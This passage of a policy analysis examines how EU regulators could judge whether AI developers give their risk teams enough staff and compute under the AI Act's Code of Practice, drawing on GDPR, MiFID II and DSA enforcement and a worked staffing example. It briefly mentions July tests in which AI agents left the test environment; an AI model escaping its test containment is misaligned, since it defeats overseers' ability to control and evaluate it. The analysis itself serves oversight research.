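- The **safety and security** requests covered the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent external evaluations, and monitoring once a model is on the market.
- The **copyright** requests went to companies that had not published a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office.

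The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. In a dpa news agency interview carried by the Rhein-Zeitung (2026) on 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name.

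The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. In some areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. Mondaq describes such a rule for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests. The provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

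By 11 October, 48 days after the letters went out, the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Virkkunen had confirmed an investigation into the two companies and had called a meeting of the scientific panel for 9 October. The investigation need not mean formal proceedings, because the implementing regulation allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens any. By early December, the Commission had apparently announced no formal proceedings, Article 93 measures or fines.

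The investigation could also affect which teams the AI Office can ask about. OpenAI and Anthropic might object to questions about staff who only run internal tests, since the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico's source that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that view, the AI Office could ask who was monitoring the July tests, at least those in which agents left the test environment.

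It is not publicly known whether the August letters asked about staff, budgets or computing power. The known topics are related to resources, since a company would find it hard to explain how it monitors a model without mentioning who reads the alerts, but it could describe its software and procedures without giving a headcount. The closest public reference to resources is Virkkunen's mention, reported by Arab 48, of guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this should take.

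## How other EU laws judge whether a control function has enough resources

The Commission has not yet published a decision on whether an AI developer's resources were appropriate, but laws in three other fields have similar wording. Data protection law requires organisations to give their data protection officer the resources the job needs. Financial rules do the same for the compliance staff of investment firms, and the Digital Services Act does so for those of the largest online platforms. These laws are useful comparisons because they leave the amount open, so authorities and auditors have had to decide whether a company provided enough. The AI Office need not follow those decisions when it interprets "appropriate" in Measure 8.2, because none of these laws governs general-purpose AI models.

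### Data protection officers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on data protection law, monitors whether they follow it and deals with the supervisory authority. Under Article 38(2), the organisation must give the officer the resources needed to carry out these tasks and maintain their expertise, as well as access to personal data and processing operations.

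Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, began 25 audits of the officer's role in 2018, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Decision of the National Commission sitting in restricted formation on Deliberation n°38FR/2021*. In 2021 it issued a series of decisions on the subject, and in at least three cases it found that the officer lacked the necessary resources:

- On 31 May 2021 it fined a company €18,000. As GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid-726* summarises the case, the company had not involved the officer in all data protection matters and had not provided the necessary resources.
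- It fined another company €13,200. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker, this company also had no control plan to demonstrate that the officer was doing the job adequately.
- In October 2021 it imposed another fine of €18,000, which Conformally, a compliance website, lists with almost the same findings. This is probably the public entity in Deceptive Patterns' account, which the CNPD found in breach of four separate obligations.

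Clifford Chance's *The CNPD publishes its first decisions and sanctions under the GDPR* (2021) describes a decision, possibly one of these, about a corporate group with a single data protection officer at group level. The CNPD found that this arrangement did not satisfy the law because the officer was not directly involved in the Luxembourg company's affairs and did not have sufficient resources.

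These summaries say that there was a shortage, but not how many hours or posts the officer had. They therefore establish that a shortage can be an infringement, but give little help in judging how large it must be. In all of them, there was also evidence that the officer was not involved in work that the law requires. Most shortages probably come to light this way, because an authority can more easily see that nobody consulted the officer than work out how many hours the officer should have had.

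Unlike Article 55 of the AI Act, Article 38(2) of the GDPR makes providing resources a duty in its own right, so the CNPD could list the shortage as a separate breach.

The fines were small next to the GDPR's maximum for this kind of breach, which is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They were not trivial by Luxembourg's standards, since the fine of May 2021 is the fourth largest of the 34 that GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists for the country. But if a part-time officer costs €45,000 a year, a company saves more than €18,000 by leaving the post empty for five months, so a fine of this size works mainly as a warning. An order to comply is more useful, because the company has to keep paying for the post afterwards. Data protection authorities can issue such orders, but the Commission would find it difficult to order an AI developer to hire.

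#### The European survey

In September 2022, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, chose the position of data protection officers for a coordinated investigation. It published the results in January 2024 in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPB Review of compliance with GDPR obligations relating to DPOs* (2024), 25 authorities took part. They found some encouraging signs, such as officers with the necessary skills, but also persistent problems, including insufficient resources and a lack of independence.

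By then the GDPR had applied for more than five years. It explicitly required organisations to give their data protection officers resources, and organisations had known the officers' tasks since the law was adopted. If shortages persisted under those conditions, the word "appropriate" in the Code will probably not be enough to make AI developers resource their risk teams properly.

Two of the authorities' concerns are about officers' time. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB*, some organisations gave their officers tasks outside the GDPR, which could also create a conflict of interest. Several authorities worried about external officers who take on too many clients. An external officer who works 1,600 hours a year and has 40 clients can spend an average of 40 hours, or one working week, on each. Every client can truthfully report that it has a qualified officer, so counting posts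 would not show how little time the officer has for each one.

### Compliance staff in investment firms

Financial regulators give much more detail on how to judge resources. Article 22 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which supplements the EU's main law on investment services (MiFID II), requires firms to have a permanent and independent compliance function, the team that checks whether the firm follows investor protection rules. This team must have the necessary authority, resources, expertise and access to information. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains these requirements in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II compliance function requirements* (2020).

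The guidelines base resources on a risk assessment and set no minimum number of staff or share of revenue. The compliance function assesses where the firm is most likely to break the rules, and the firm uses the result to set the work programme and allocate resources. Four expectations in the guidelines directly address whether those resources are enough.

First, where a firm sets budgets for its departments, the compliance budget should be consistent with the level of compliance risk. Measure 8.2 takes a similar approach.

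Management should also consult the compliance officer before it decides on that budget. It doesn't need the officer's consent, but once it has consulted the officer, it can't plausibly claim that nobody told it about a shortage.

If a firm significantly extends a business unit's activities, it should extend the compliance function "similarly", though only "as necessary in view of changes to the firm's compliance risk". The first phrase ties the extension to business growth and the second ties it to risk, and these may not rise by the same amount. Suppose one firm doubles its sales of a simple savings fund to existing customers, while another starts selling complex derivatives to the public. The first firm has grown more, but the second probably needs more new compliance staff. Senior management should check at least once a year whether staff numbers and expertise are still adequate.

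Finally, the firm should document every decision to cut the budget significantly and explain it in detail. ESMA does not define "significant", and a firm could avoid the rule by freezing the budget while the work doubles. The expectation on growth partly covers this gap. The guidelines may also help by saying that the compliance officer should record in the function's reports when senior management departs from an important recommendation by the compliance function. A refused request for five analysts could well qualify, and the people who refused the money would not control how the record describes the refusal.

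The guidelines cover more than money and headcount. The compliance function should have sufficient IT resources and access to all relevant databases. The officer should be able to attend senior management meetings where relevant, and the firm should explain any refusal in writing. Someone must cover for the officer during absences. If compliance staff also do other work, such as anti-money-laundering checks, the firm must still keep enough resources for compliance with investment rules "at all times". Small firms with simple business may not need a full-time officer. Staff headcount is one of ten criteria for deciding whether this exemption applies, and a firm that relies on it should record why.

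#### How supervisors use these expectations

Financial supervisors assess resources before anything has gone wrong. An investment firm needs authorisation to do business, and under the guidelines the national authority should first assess whether the firm's compliance function is "adequately resourced and organised". The authority can make improvements a condition of the licence. After authorisation, it should keep checking, with more attention to riskier firms, and give firms reasonable time to make changes. Many disagreements about staff can therefore be resolved by hiring someone, without a decision on whether the firm broke the law.

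Supervisors also collect information that makes shortages easier to spot. The compliance function's regular reports should cover its total staff, their qualifications and any changes since the previous report, and some authorities receive these reports routinely. Some Member States require compliance officers to complete a yearly questionnaire, which ESMA suggests could be machine-readable so that software can flag unusual answers. In some countries, a firm that replaces its compliance officer must explain why, because the change may signal tension with management. If AI developers had to send such a notice, the AI Office would have learned directly what happened to OpenAI's preparedness team in the summer of 2026.

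Firms and authorities must make "every effort" to comply with the guidelines, which do not bind firms in the way that Article 22 does. Each national authority tells ESMA whether it complies. According to ESMA's published compliance table, the Greek markets authority has built the guidelines into its supervision, and the Spanish one also complies. Signatories to the Code have no comparable detail on what their boards should ask before approving a risk budget.

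### Compliance functions under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the closest of the three laws to the Code. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which here include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or to minors. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 41(1), which requires a compliance function with "sufficient authority, stature and resources". Under Article 41(7), the management body must also ensure that "adequate resources" go to managing these risks.

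That second duty is very similar to Measure 8.2 but leaves less room for argument, because it requires the board to "ensure" the result, while the Code has the board "oversee" the allocation.

An independent auditor examines compliance with these duties every year and grades each one as positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, the platform sets the benchmarks. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria, though auditors can still comment on the platform's choice. The choice of benchmark matters little for a duty to publish a report twice a year, but it largely determines the grade for a duty to provide adequate resources.

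#### Two audits of X

The social network X has had two auditors, and their reports show how differently they could test the same words.

| | FTI Consulting, August 2023 to August 2024 | BDO, August 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 41(1): authority, stature and resources | positive, despite doubts about authority and stature | positive |
| Main evidence | written answers, interviews, policy documents | interviews, a description of duties, the reporting line, the board's approval of the structure |
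| Article 41(7): adequate resources for managing risks | positive with comments | positive |
| Main evidence | interviews and documents, some with redactions; nothing on resources | interviews, records of the board's involvement, job titles |

In X's *Independent Audit* (2024), FTI noticed that the rest of the business had repeatedly been slow to respond to the compliance function's requests. FTI therefore doubted whether the function had enough authority, but accepted that the business might still be adapting to a new law. Response speed is a good test of authority because it shows whether the rest of the business takes the function's requests seriously.

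FTI was less demanding about resources. X had provided no evidence of how it managed them, and its 2023 risk assessment had been late. FTI still found no breach, because it had seen no evidence of one. It recommended keeping full minutes of all meetings that review risk assessments. But if a lack of evidence counts in a company's favour, the company is better off keeping no staffing records than keeping records that show a shortage. The AI Office should not copy this approach, especially since Measure 10.1 requires signatories to be able to show that they follow the Code.

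The same audit gave X a negative grade on a neighbouring duty, Article 42(2), which requires platforms to report their content moderation staff by language, along with the staff's qualifications and the accuracy of moderation. X had published one accuracy figure instead of one for each language, and it declined to discuss qualifications in a live session. An auditor can apparently reach a negative conclusion fairly easily when the law specifies what the report must contain.

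In the audit that X (2025) published, BDO established that resources existed by asking staff about them and inspecting what appears, despite a redaction, to be a list of people and their titles. The report does not compare the number of people with the amount of work, so it does not show whether there were enough of them.

BDO's conclusion has another problem. Under Article 41(7), resources must be adequate for managing the risks that the platform has identified, but BDO reached no conclusion on whether X had met its main duties to identify and mitigate those risks, because the Commission was investigating the same question. It is hard to judge whether a team is large enough to manage the risks without a view on whether the company has found them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) argues that the Act does not allow auditors to skip provisions that are under investigation.

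According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X was one of only two companies among the nineteen services with two rounds of reports to change auditor, and it did so after a relatively critical first report. This doesn't prove that X was looking for better grades, since its compliance officer had started only in March 2024 and the function may have been stronger in its second year. But the platform chooses and pays its auditor, and its grade improved under a test that was easier to pass.

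#### The other platforms, and the Commission

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which compares the audits of 23 services, shows similar results. On each of the seven paragraphs of Article 41, between 88% and 96% of conclusions were positive, compared with 79% for all duties together. Article 41(7) had the lowest figure, 88%, with about 20 of the 23 services passing without comment. All the negative conclusions on Article 41 concerned one platform, which KPMG does not name in that part of its analysis.

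Large platforms may get high marks because they are mostly rich companies that have given their compliance staff enough, or because the duty is easy to meet on paper. The second explanation probably accounts for many of the high marks. KPMG, which also audits platforms itself, reports that auditors often could not rely on the companies' own governance controls because these were missing, and had to examine the underlying evidence directly. The auditors' remarks mostly concerned documents, such as missing approvals and poor evidence of the compliance function's role and reporting lines. The duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks also received some of the highest numbers of comments, so it would be a little surprising if the teams doing that work nearly always had everything they needed.

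The Commission has concentrated on other parts of the Act. KPMG counted 58 requests for information from the Commission, which led to 15 investigations. Most requests concerned risk assessments, recommender systems, advertising and the protection of minors. Article 41 was not among the ten provisions in the Commission's proceedings against X in August 2025. This suggests that the Commission prefers to pursue failed results and gives less attention to the compliance function, even where the law sets a separate duty to resource it.

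### Which tests carry over to AI developers

The most useful tests from the three fields need no agreed figure for how large a team should be.

| Test | Where it comes from | Use for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Did management consult the risk officer before setting the budget? | ESMA's guidelines | carries over unchanged |
| Did management explain significant cuts in writing? | ESMA's guidelines | carries over, and should include computing power that other teams take back |
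| Did the function grow when the business did? | ESMA's guidelines | carries over if "growth" means growth in risk |
| How much time do the responsible people really have? | the data protection survey | carries over, especially to shared and part-time roles |
| Was required work late or missing? | the CNPD's decisions, FTI's audit | carries over |
| How quickly do other teams answer the function's requests? | FTI's audit | carries over |
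| Are there people with suitable titles and a reporting line? | BDO's audit | shows that a function exists, not that it has enough |
| Does the company look unusual among its peers? | supervisors' questionnaires | weak, because there are few peers |
| Is the function good enough for a licence? | authorisation of investment firms | does not carry over; the AI Act has no licence for models |

The growth test needs the most adjustment for AI developers. An investment firm usually expands in ways a supervisor can see, such as by opening a branch or selling a new product. An AI developer's risks can grow without any such sign, so a change in the model or in how people use it has to prompt the review.

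The CNPD's objection to a remote group officer should also be applied to AI developers with care. A developer's European subsidiary may have few technical staff, while the people who test the model work in California. This could be sensible, since the model is there too. The Luxembourg case suggests checking whether the group's experts actually work on the risks for which the European company is responsible.

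Staffing comparisons between companies are much harder to interpret for AI developers than for investment firms, because there are so few AI developers. National supervisors can compare many investment firms that sell similar products under the same rules, so an unusually small compliance team stands out. If one of ten AI developers has a risk team half the usual size, it might be neglecting its duties, or it might have fewer models, better software or a narrower definition of who belongs to the team. The AI Office would learn more by comparing each company's requests, approvals and backlog from one year to the next.

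Peers can be a poor standard even when there are many of them. The data protection authorities found shortages across Europe, so an organisation could have matched the typical officer's budget and still provided too little. The risk is greater among a few AI developers competing to release models, because each could cite the others' small teams to justify its own.

The three older functions also have fairly settled tasks. The GDPR sets out a data protection officer's duties, and a compliance officer can estimate next year's hours from last year's work programme. Systemic-risk work changes much faster. A company might need twenty people to read suspicious transcripts one year and only five the next, because a monitoring model has taken over the first check. But those five may need new skills and far more computing power, and the next model may behave in a way that the monitor misses. Because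 last year's headcount could be too high or too low, a board has to base its estimate on the work the current model requires.

There is hardly any precedent for judging whether a team has enough computing power. The nearest equivalent is ESMA's "sufficient IT resources", but an AI developer's risk team has to compete with the firm's main product for the same machines, which a compliance team rarely does. Neither the CNPD's decisions nor the audits of X offer a way to judge how much computing power the risk team should get.

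## Testing adequacy on a worked example

A board member, an auditor or the AI Office has four ways to check whether a provider has enough resources to manage systemic risk. They can count what the provider puts in, examine how it decided on that amount, look at the results of the work, or compare the provider with others.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
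| Inputs: headcount, budget, share of compute | a team too small for the work on any reasonable assumptions | whether people have the right skills, access and time | payroll and compute records, with a definition of what counts |
| Process: who decided, on what information, with what record | refused requests, decisions made without the risk officer | a careful decision that is still wrong | requests, board papers, dated decisions |
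| Results: late or skipped evaluations, missed incidents | shortages that have already affected the work | shortages that luck has hidden so far | planned and actual dates, alert backlogs, later findings by outsiders |
| Peers: the same figures at other companies | a company far out of line | a shortage that all the companies share | figures based on the same definitions |

### Inputs

Published proposals for safety resources mostly use percentages. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require companies to use one percentage of their compute for outside customers and another for safety research, ideally transparent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's own economic model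 starts from a lab that puts 5% of its compute into safety research, but this is a scenario assumption, not a recommendation. None of these figures changes with the number of models a company releases.

Compute is easier to measure than to classify. Gan notes that outsiders can detect and quantify it, and a cloud provider can see whether a job is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, partly because genuine safety research can also make models more capable. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The share of such a pool that counts as safety research depends on how the company labels each job.

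Growth in total compute further complicates the figures. Total compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a team with a constant 5% share has twice as much compute after six months, while the share of a team with a fixed number of processors falls from 5% to 2.5%. Early research also protects more than late research, because safety knowledge in Gan's model reduces all later risk. But a company could report a respectable yearly average even if its safety team received most of its compute for the year in December, when that year's models were already on the market.

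An input test is still useful as a first check. If the work needs at least nine people and the company has three, the company should explain the shortfall.

### Process

Internal audit is the usual way to test a process. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) says that internal audit evaluates whether a company's risk management, control and governance are adequate and effective, and gives the board assurance about them. An auditor can ask whether the Chief Risk Officer's request reached the board, what the board knew when it decided, and who could take resources back afterwards.

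Some of the evidence is in the Model Report, which under Measure 7.2(3) of the Code describes how the company decided to go ahead with a model, including whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. An auditor can compare this account with the evaluators' working conditions to find out whether the people who approved the release knew that a test had been cut short.

Schuett also warns that senior management can capture internal audit, and that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. An auditor who has never run a model evaluation may accept a poor test because it is well documented. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests that internal auditors could engage a red team to check whether the rest of the company had identified all the relevant risks. They would then have evidence about the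 quality of the work as well as the paperwork. But the paper also describes AI-specific auditing as a profession in its infancy and notes that medium-sized research labs usually have no internal audit team.

Audit frequency is a further difficulty. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how to set audit intervals that keep findings relevant without creating too much friction. If a company releases a model every two months, a yearly audit may not examine a staffing decision until after six releases. A short check before each release, with a full audit once a year, would fit that schedule better.

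### Results

Serious incidents are too rare to show much about staffing. Suppose that thin staffing triples a company's yearly chance of a serious incident, from 2% to 6%. The well-staffed company then has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, but the thinly staffed company still has a 54% chance. Ten years without a serious incident would therefore barely help a supervisor tell the two companies apart.

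Late, shortened and skipped evaluations are better evidence because there are many more of them. A company with six releases a year and four risks to evaluate for each has 24 evaluations, each with a planned date, an actual date and a record of which tests the team ran. But the company writes the plan, and a team that plans three easy tests can easily finish on time, so someone also has to check that the plan covers the risks. Dangerous abilities that outside researchers find after release are especially useful for this check, because the company's plan does not determine what those researchers find.

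### Peers

Public comparisons of AI companies provide little information about resources. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine companies in July 2026, has ten indicators on information sharing and four on governance and accountability. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades are based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. Mistral and xAI, both signatories, did not respond. A company that publishes a lot can therefore score well without revealing how many people do the work.

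The best grade for existential safety was D+, and six companies got an F. The panel includes several prominent advocates of stricter safety measures, so other graders might be more lenient. But if the panel is roughly right, even the best company is a poor standard for the others.

The public also has less information to compare than it used to. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that average scores on a transparency index for AI developers fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what companies disclose about compute. The AI Office can compare providers more easily because it can ask all of them for the same figures under the same definitions.

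### How many evaluators does Northmoor need?

Suppose that Northmoor, the invented company from earlier sections, has grown and now releases six models a year. The calculation below takes the four specified risks and the figure of 20 business days from the Code. The rest is assumed:

- every release needs a full internal evaluation for each of the four risks, and Northmoor has found no other systemic risks;
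- each evaluation occupies one team for 20 business days, and Northmoor cannot reuse earlier results;
- a team has four people, each of whom works 220 days a year;
- any team can evaluate any risk, and releases come at regular intervals.

The workload is 6 × 4 × 20 = 480 team-days a year. At 220 days per team, that takes about 2.2 teams, or 8.7 people, so Northmoor needs nine.

This minimum follows from the stated assumptions and does not appear in the Code. Because the 20 days are elapsed time, Northmoor would need only about half as many people if each team could competently run two evaluations at once.

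The nine people only run evaluations. Northmoor needs others to build new tests, monitor its models, secure them, respond to incidents and audit the work. Staffing just one post around the clock would take about five more people.

With nine people, Northmoor also has almost no slack. One release takes 80 team-days of work, which 2.2 teams finish in about 37 working days, and Northmoor releases a model every 37 working days. If one evaluation runs a week late, the delay carries over into the next release. If the final version of a model is ready only 20 days before release, Northmoor needs four teams at once, or 16 people. It also needs 16 if each risk requires its own specialists. Each specialist team would then spend 120 days a year on evaluations and have 100 left to develop better ones.

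| Case | Team-days a year | Teams | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| six releases | 480 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| twelve releases | 960 | 4.4 | 17.5 |
| three of the six releases are "similarly safe or safer" (generous reading) | 240, plus benchmarks | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| tools halve the time per evaluation | 240 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| twelve releases, and tools halve the time | 480 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| six releases, with separate specialists for each risk | 480 | 4 | 16 |

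#### Releases double and staff stay the same

With twelve releases, nine people have about ten days for each of 48 evaluations. The headcount is the same as the year before, so the shortage is visible only in the time available per evaluation.

Of the other tests, a process test could detect the shortfall first, by checking whether the board reassessed the evaluation team when it approved the faster schedule. A results test would detect it a few months later, as evaluations ran late or dropped parts of their plan. A headcount comparison could mislead, since a competitor with nine evaluators and three releases would have the same headcount but four times as long for each evaluation.

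Ten days might still be enough for reruns of established tests. Otherwise Northmoor could hire nine more people or release fewer models.

#### Half the releases are "similarly safe or safer"

The saving depends on how one reads the Code. The exception in Appendix 3.5 covers outside evaluators and does not expressly waive internal evaluations. On a strict reading, Northmoor therefore still needs nine people, and the exception reduces only the outside evaluators' work.

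The generous reading relies on the principle in recital (c) against duplicating assessments, and on Appendix 2.2, which refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the full process. Measure 1.2 is narrower than the recital because it mentions only "the model's previous" assessments, which may not include those of a different model. Northmoor could reasonably do less work on a model that closely resembles an earlier one, but relying on this reading to cut the team to five would be risky.

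Cutting the team creates another risk. If the reference model loses its status, for example because of an incident, Northmoor has six months to find another one or complete the work it had left out. If all three exempt releases relied on the same model for all four risks and Northmoor found no replacement, it would have to complete 240 team-days of work in about 110 working days. That would take nearly nine people on top of those doing the regular work. A company that uses the exemption needs a plan for finding these extra people.

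#### Tools halve the time

If tools cut each evaluation to ten days, Northmoor needs 4.4 people to run the evaluations. If two engineers maintain the tools, the total is 6.4, so the net saving is a little over two posts. The saving also depends on which part of the work gets faster. Most of the time in METR's standard test goes into setup, fixing problems and reviewing results, so faster runs alone would save little.

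### Enough people but poor decisions, and the reverse

Two more invented companies show how the tests can conflict. Each plans six releases a year and starts from the same assumptions as Northmoor.

**Eastholm** has 30 evaluators, more than three times the floor. They work for the Head of Research, who can take back their compute. He does so during a large training run in the autumn, and the evaluators have only seven working days with each of the year's last two models. Nobody tells the board, whose only minute on resourcing reads "safety resourcing noted".

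Eastholm easily passes an input test but fails a process test. Its results are also poor, since eight of its 24 evaluations got about a third of the usual time. More staff would not have helped, because the evaluators lacked compute and the authority to keep it. Measure 8.2 requires the board to oversee the allocation, and it would not have done so even if all eight evaluations had turned out well.

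**Westerby** has six evaluators, fewer than the floor. The Chief Risk Officer asked for nine, and the board discussed the request using the workload calculation. Westerby could not find three more qualified people in time, so the board cut the year's releases from six to four and recorded why. Four releases need 320 team-days, or 5.8 people. Westerby fails a test based on its original plan, but its resources match its reduced workload.

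Suppose that Westerby's board keeps the same careful record but goes ahead with six releases. Six people provide 330 team-days against a need for 480, so the team lacks time for seven or eight evaluations. The board knew this, so its careful record counts against it. A supervisor that gave credit for the process alone would reward the company for recording a shortfall that it did not fix.

Process and results together therefore deserve the most weight. Inputs help identify what to examine, and comparisons with peers can raise questions about adequacy but are rarely enough to resolve them.

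### Objections to measuring adequacy

Companies can relabel staff to improve their figures, much as the Code's drafters feared they would relabel research. If the AI Office asks how many safety staff a company has, the company may give product engineers safety titles.

A count of evaluations and working days is harder to manipulate than a count of job titles, because access logs and test records show who ran what and when. But a company can relabel work too, for example by calling a new model an update so that it appears to owe fewer evaluations. Measure 7.6 limits this. If a company deliberately changes a model so much that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, it must complete a full assessment before putting the changed version on the market. The AI Office would still need to check some changes that companies treat as minor.

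Automation is a stronger and largely correct objection to headcounts, since good tools can replace many people. The answer is to redo the calculation with the new time per evaluation and ask the company for evidence that the tools work. Northmoor could, for instance, evaluate one release both ways and compare what each method found. It should also count the compute that the tools use. AI Futures Project points out that some safety work, such as better monitoring, needs large amounts of compute at runtime, so spending on processors may rise as headcount falls.

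Others object that hindsight makes every incident look like a case of too few resources. After an attack, it is easy to find a refused request for staff, because every department has some. Dated records help, because they show what the company knew when it decided. An auditor can also choose which decisions to review before anyone knows how they turned out, for example by drawing two of Northmoor's six releases at random. If refused requests are just as common for releases without an incident, they do little to explain the incident.

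Hindsight can also make a thin budget look efficient after a year without incidents, and executives may cite that year as a reason to cut further. In the Hugging Face breach, responders had seen warning signs weeks earlier, so a reviewer can criticise the response without relying on what happened later.

### Does the AI Office have the staff to judge?

The objection that regulators lack expertise is the hardest to answer. The AI Office has to assess the resources of companies that pay their staff far more than it can, and published figures on its own staff differ.

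The best figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament before August 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen put the staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July, Stan (2026) gave a slightly lower number for the unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a late-September New York Times article that puts the unit at about 40 people and describes the necessary technical know-how as still being built.

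In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the whole AI Office at around 125 staff. The European Commission's page gives "more than 125", but that figure was already in use in autumn 2025, so it is probably out of date.

The number of people joining is also unclear. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people who would monitor AI companies. The existing safety unit is close to that size, so McNeil may be describing that unit rather than new posts. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 more, but some of them would run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment for AI systems.

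The assumptions used for Northmoor also give a rough idea of what 40 people can do. Suppose the office supervises ten providers with six releases each. If the whole unit worked only on these releases, it would have 8,800 working days a year, or about 147 per release, which is plenty of time to read a Model Report and ask questions about it. Repeating all four evaluations would take 320 working days per release, so the unit could do this for at most 27 of the 60 releases. In practice it could do far fewer because it has other work.

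The office can do much of what the four tests require. A lawyer or accountant can find out that the board never saw a request, or that an evaluation was given seven days instead of the planned 20. Only a specialist can judge whether seven days were enough for a particular biological test, and a unit whose technical staff come largely from cybersecurity may have few people who can. The office can consult its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Arab 48, but an advisory panel cannot replace full-time staff.

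Hiring such specialists is difficult. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, hiring procedures that took months, and an EU citizenship requirement. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The UK's AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service rates. It had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, although it has no comparable law to enforce.

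Critics want a much larger office. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP in October that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks. The Commission's spokesman calls the rules "fully fit for purpose", which does not address the complaint about staff.

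Headcount is an incomplete measure for the AI Office, as it is for Northmoor. A larger safety unit would not have shortened the EU's wait to test Anthropic's Mythos model. According to The New Indian Express, US export control orders delayed the testing by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.
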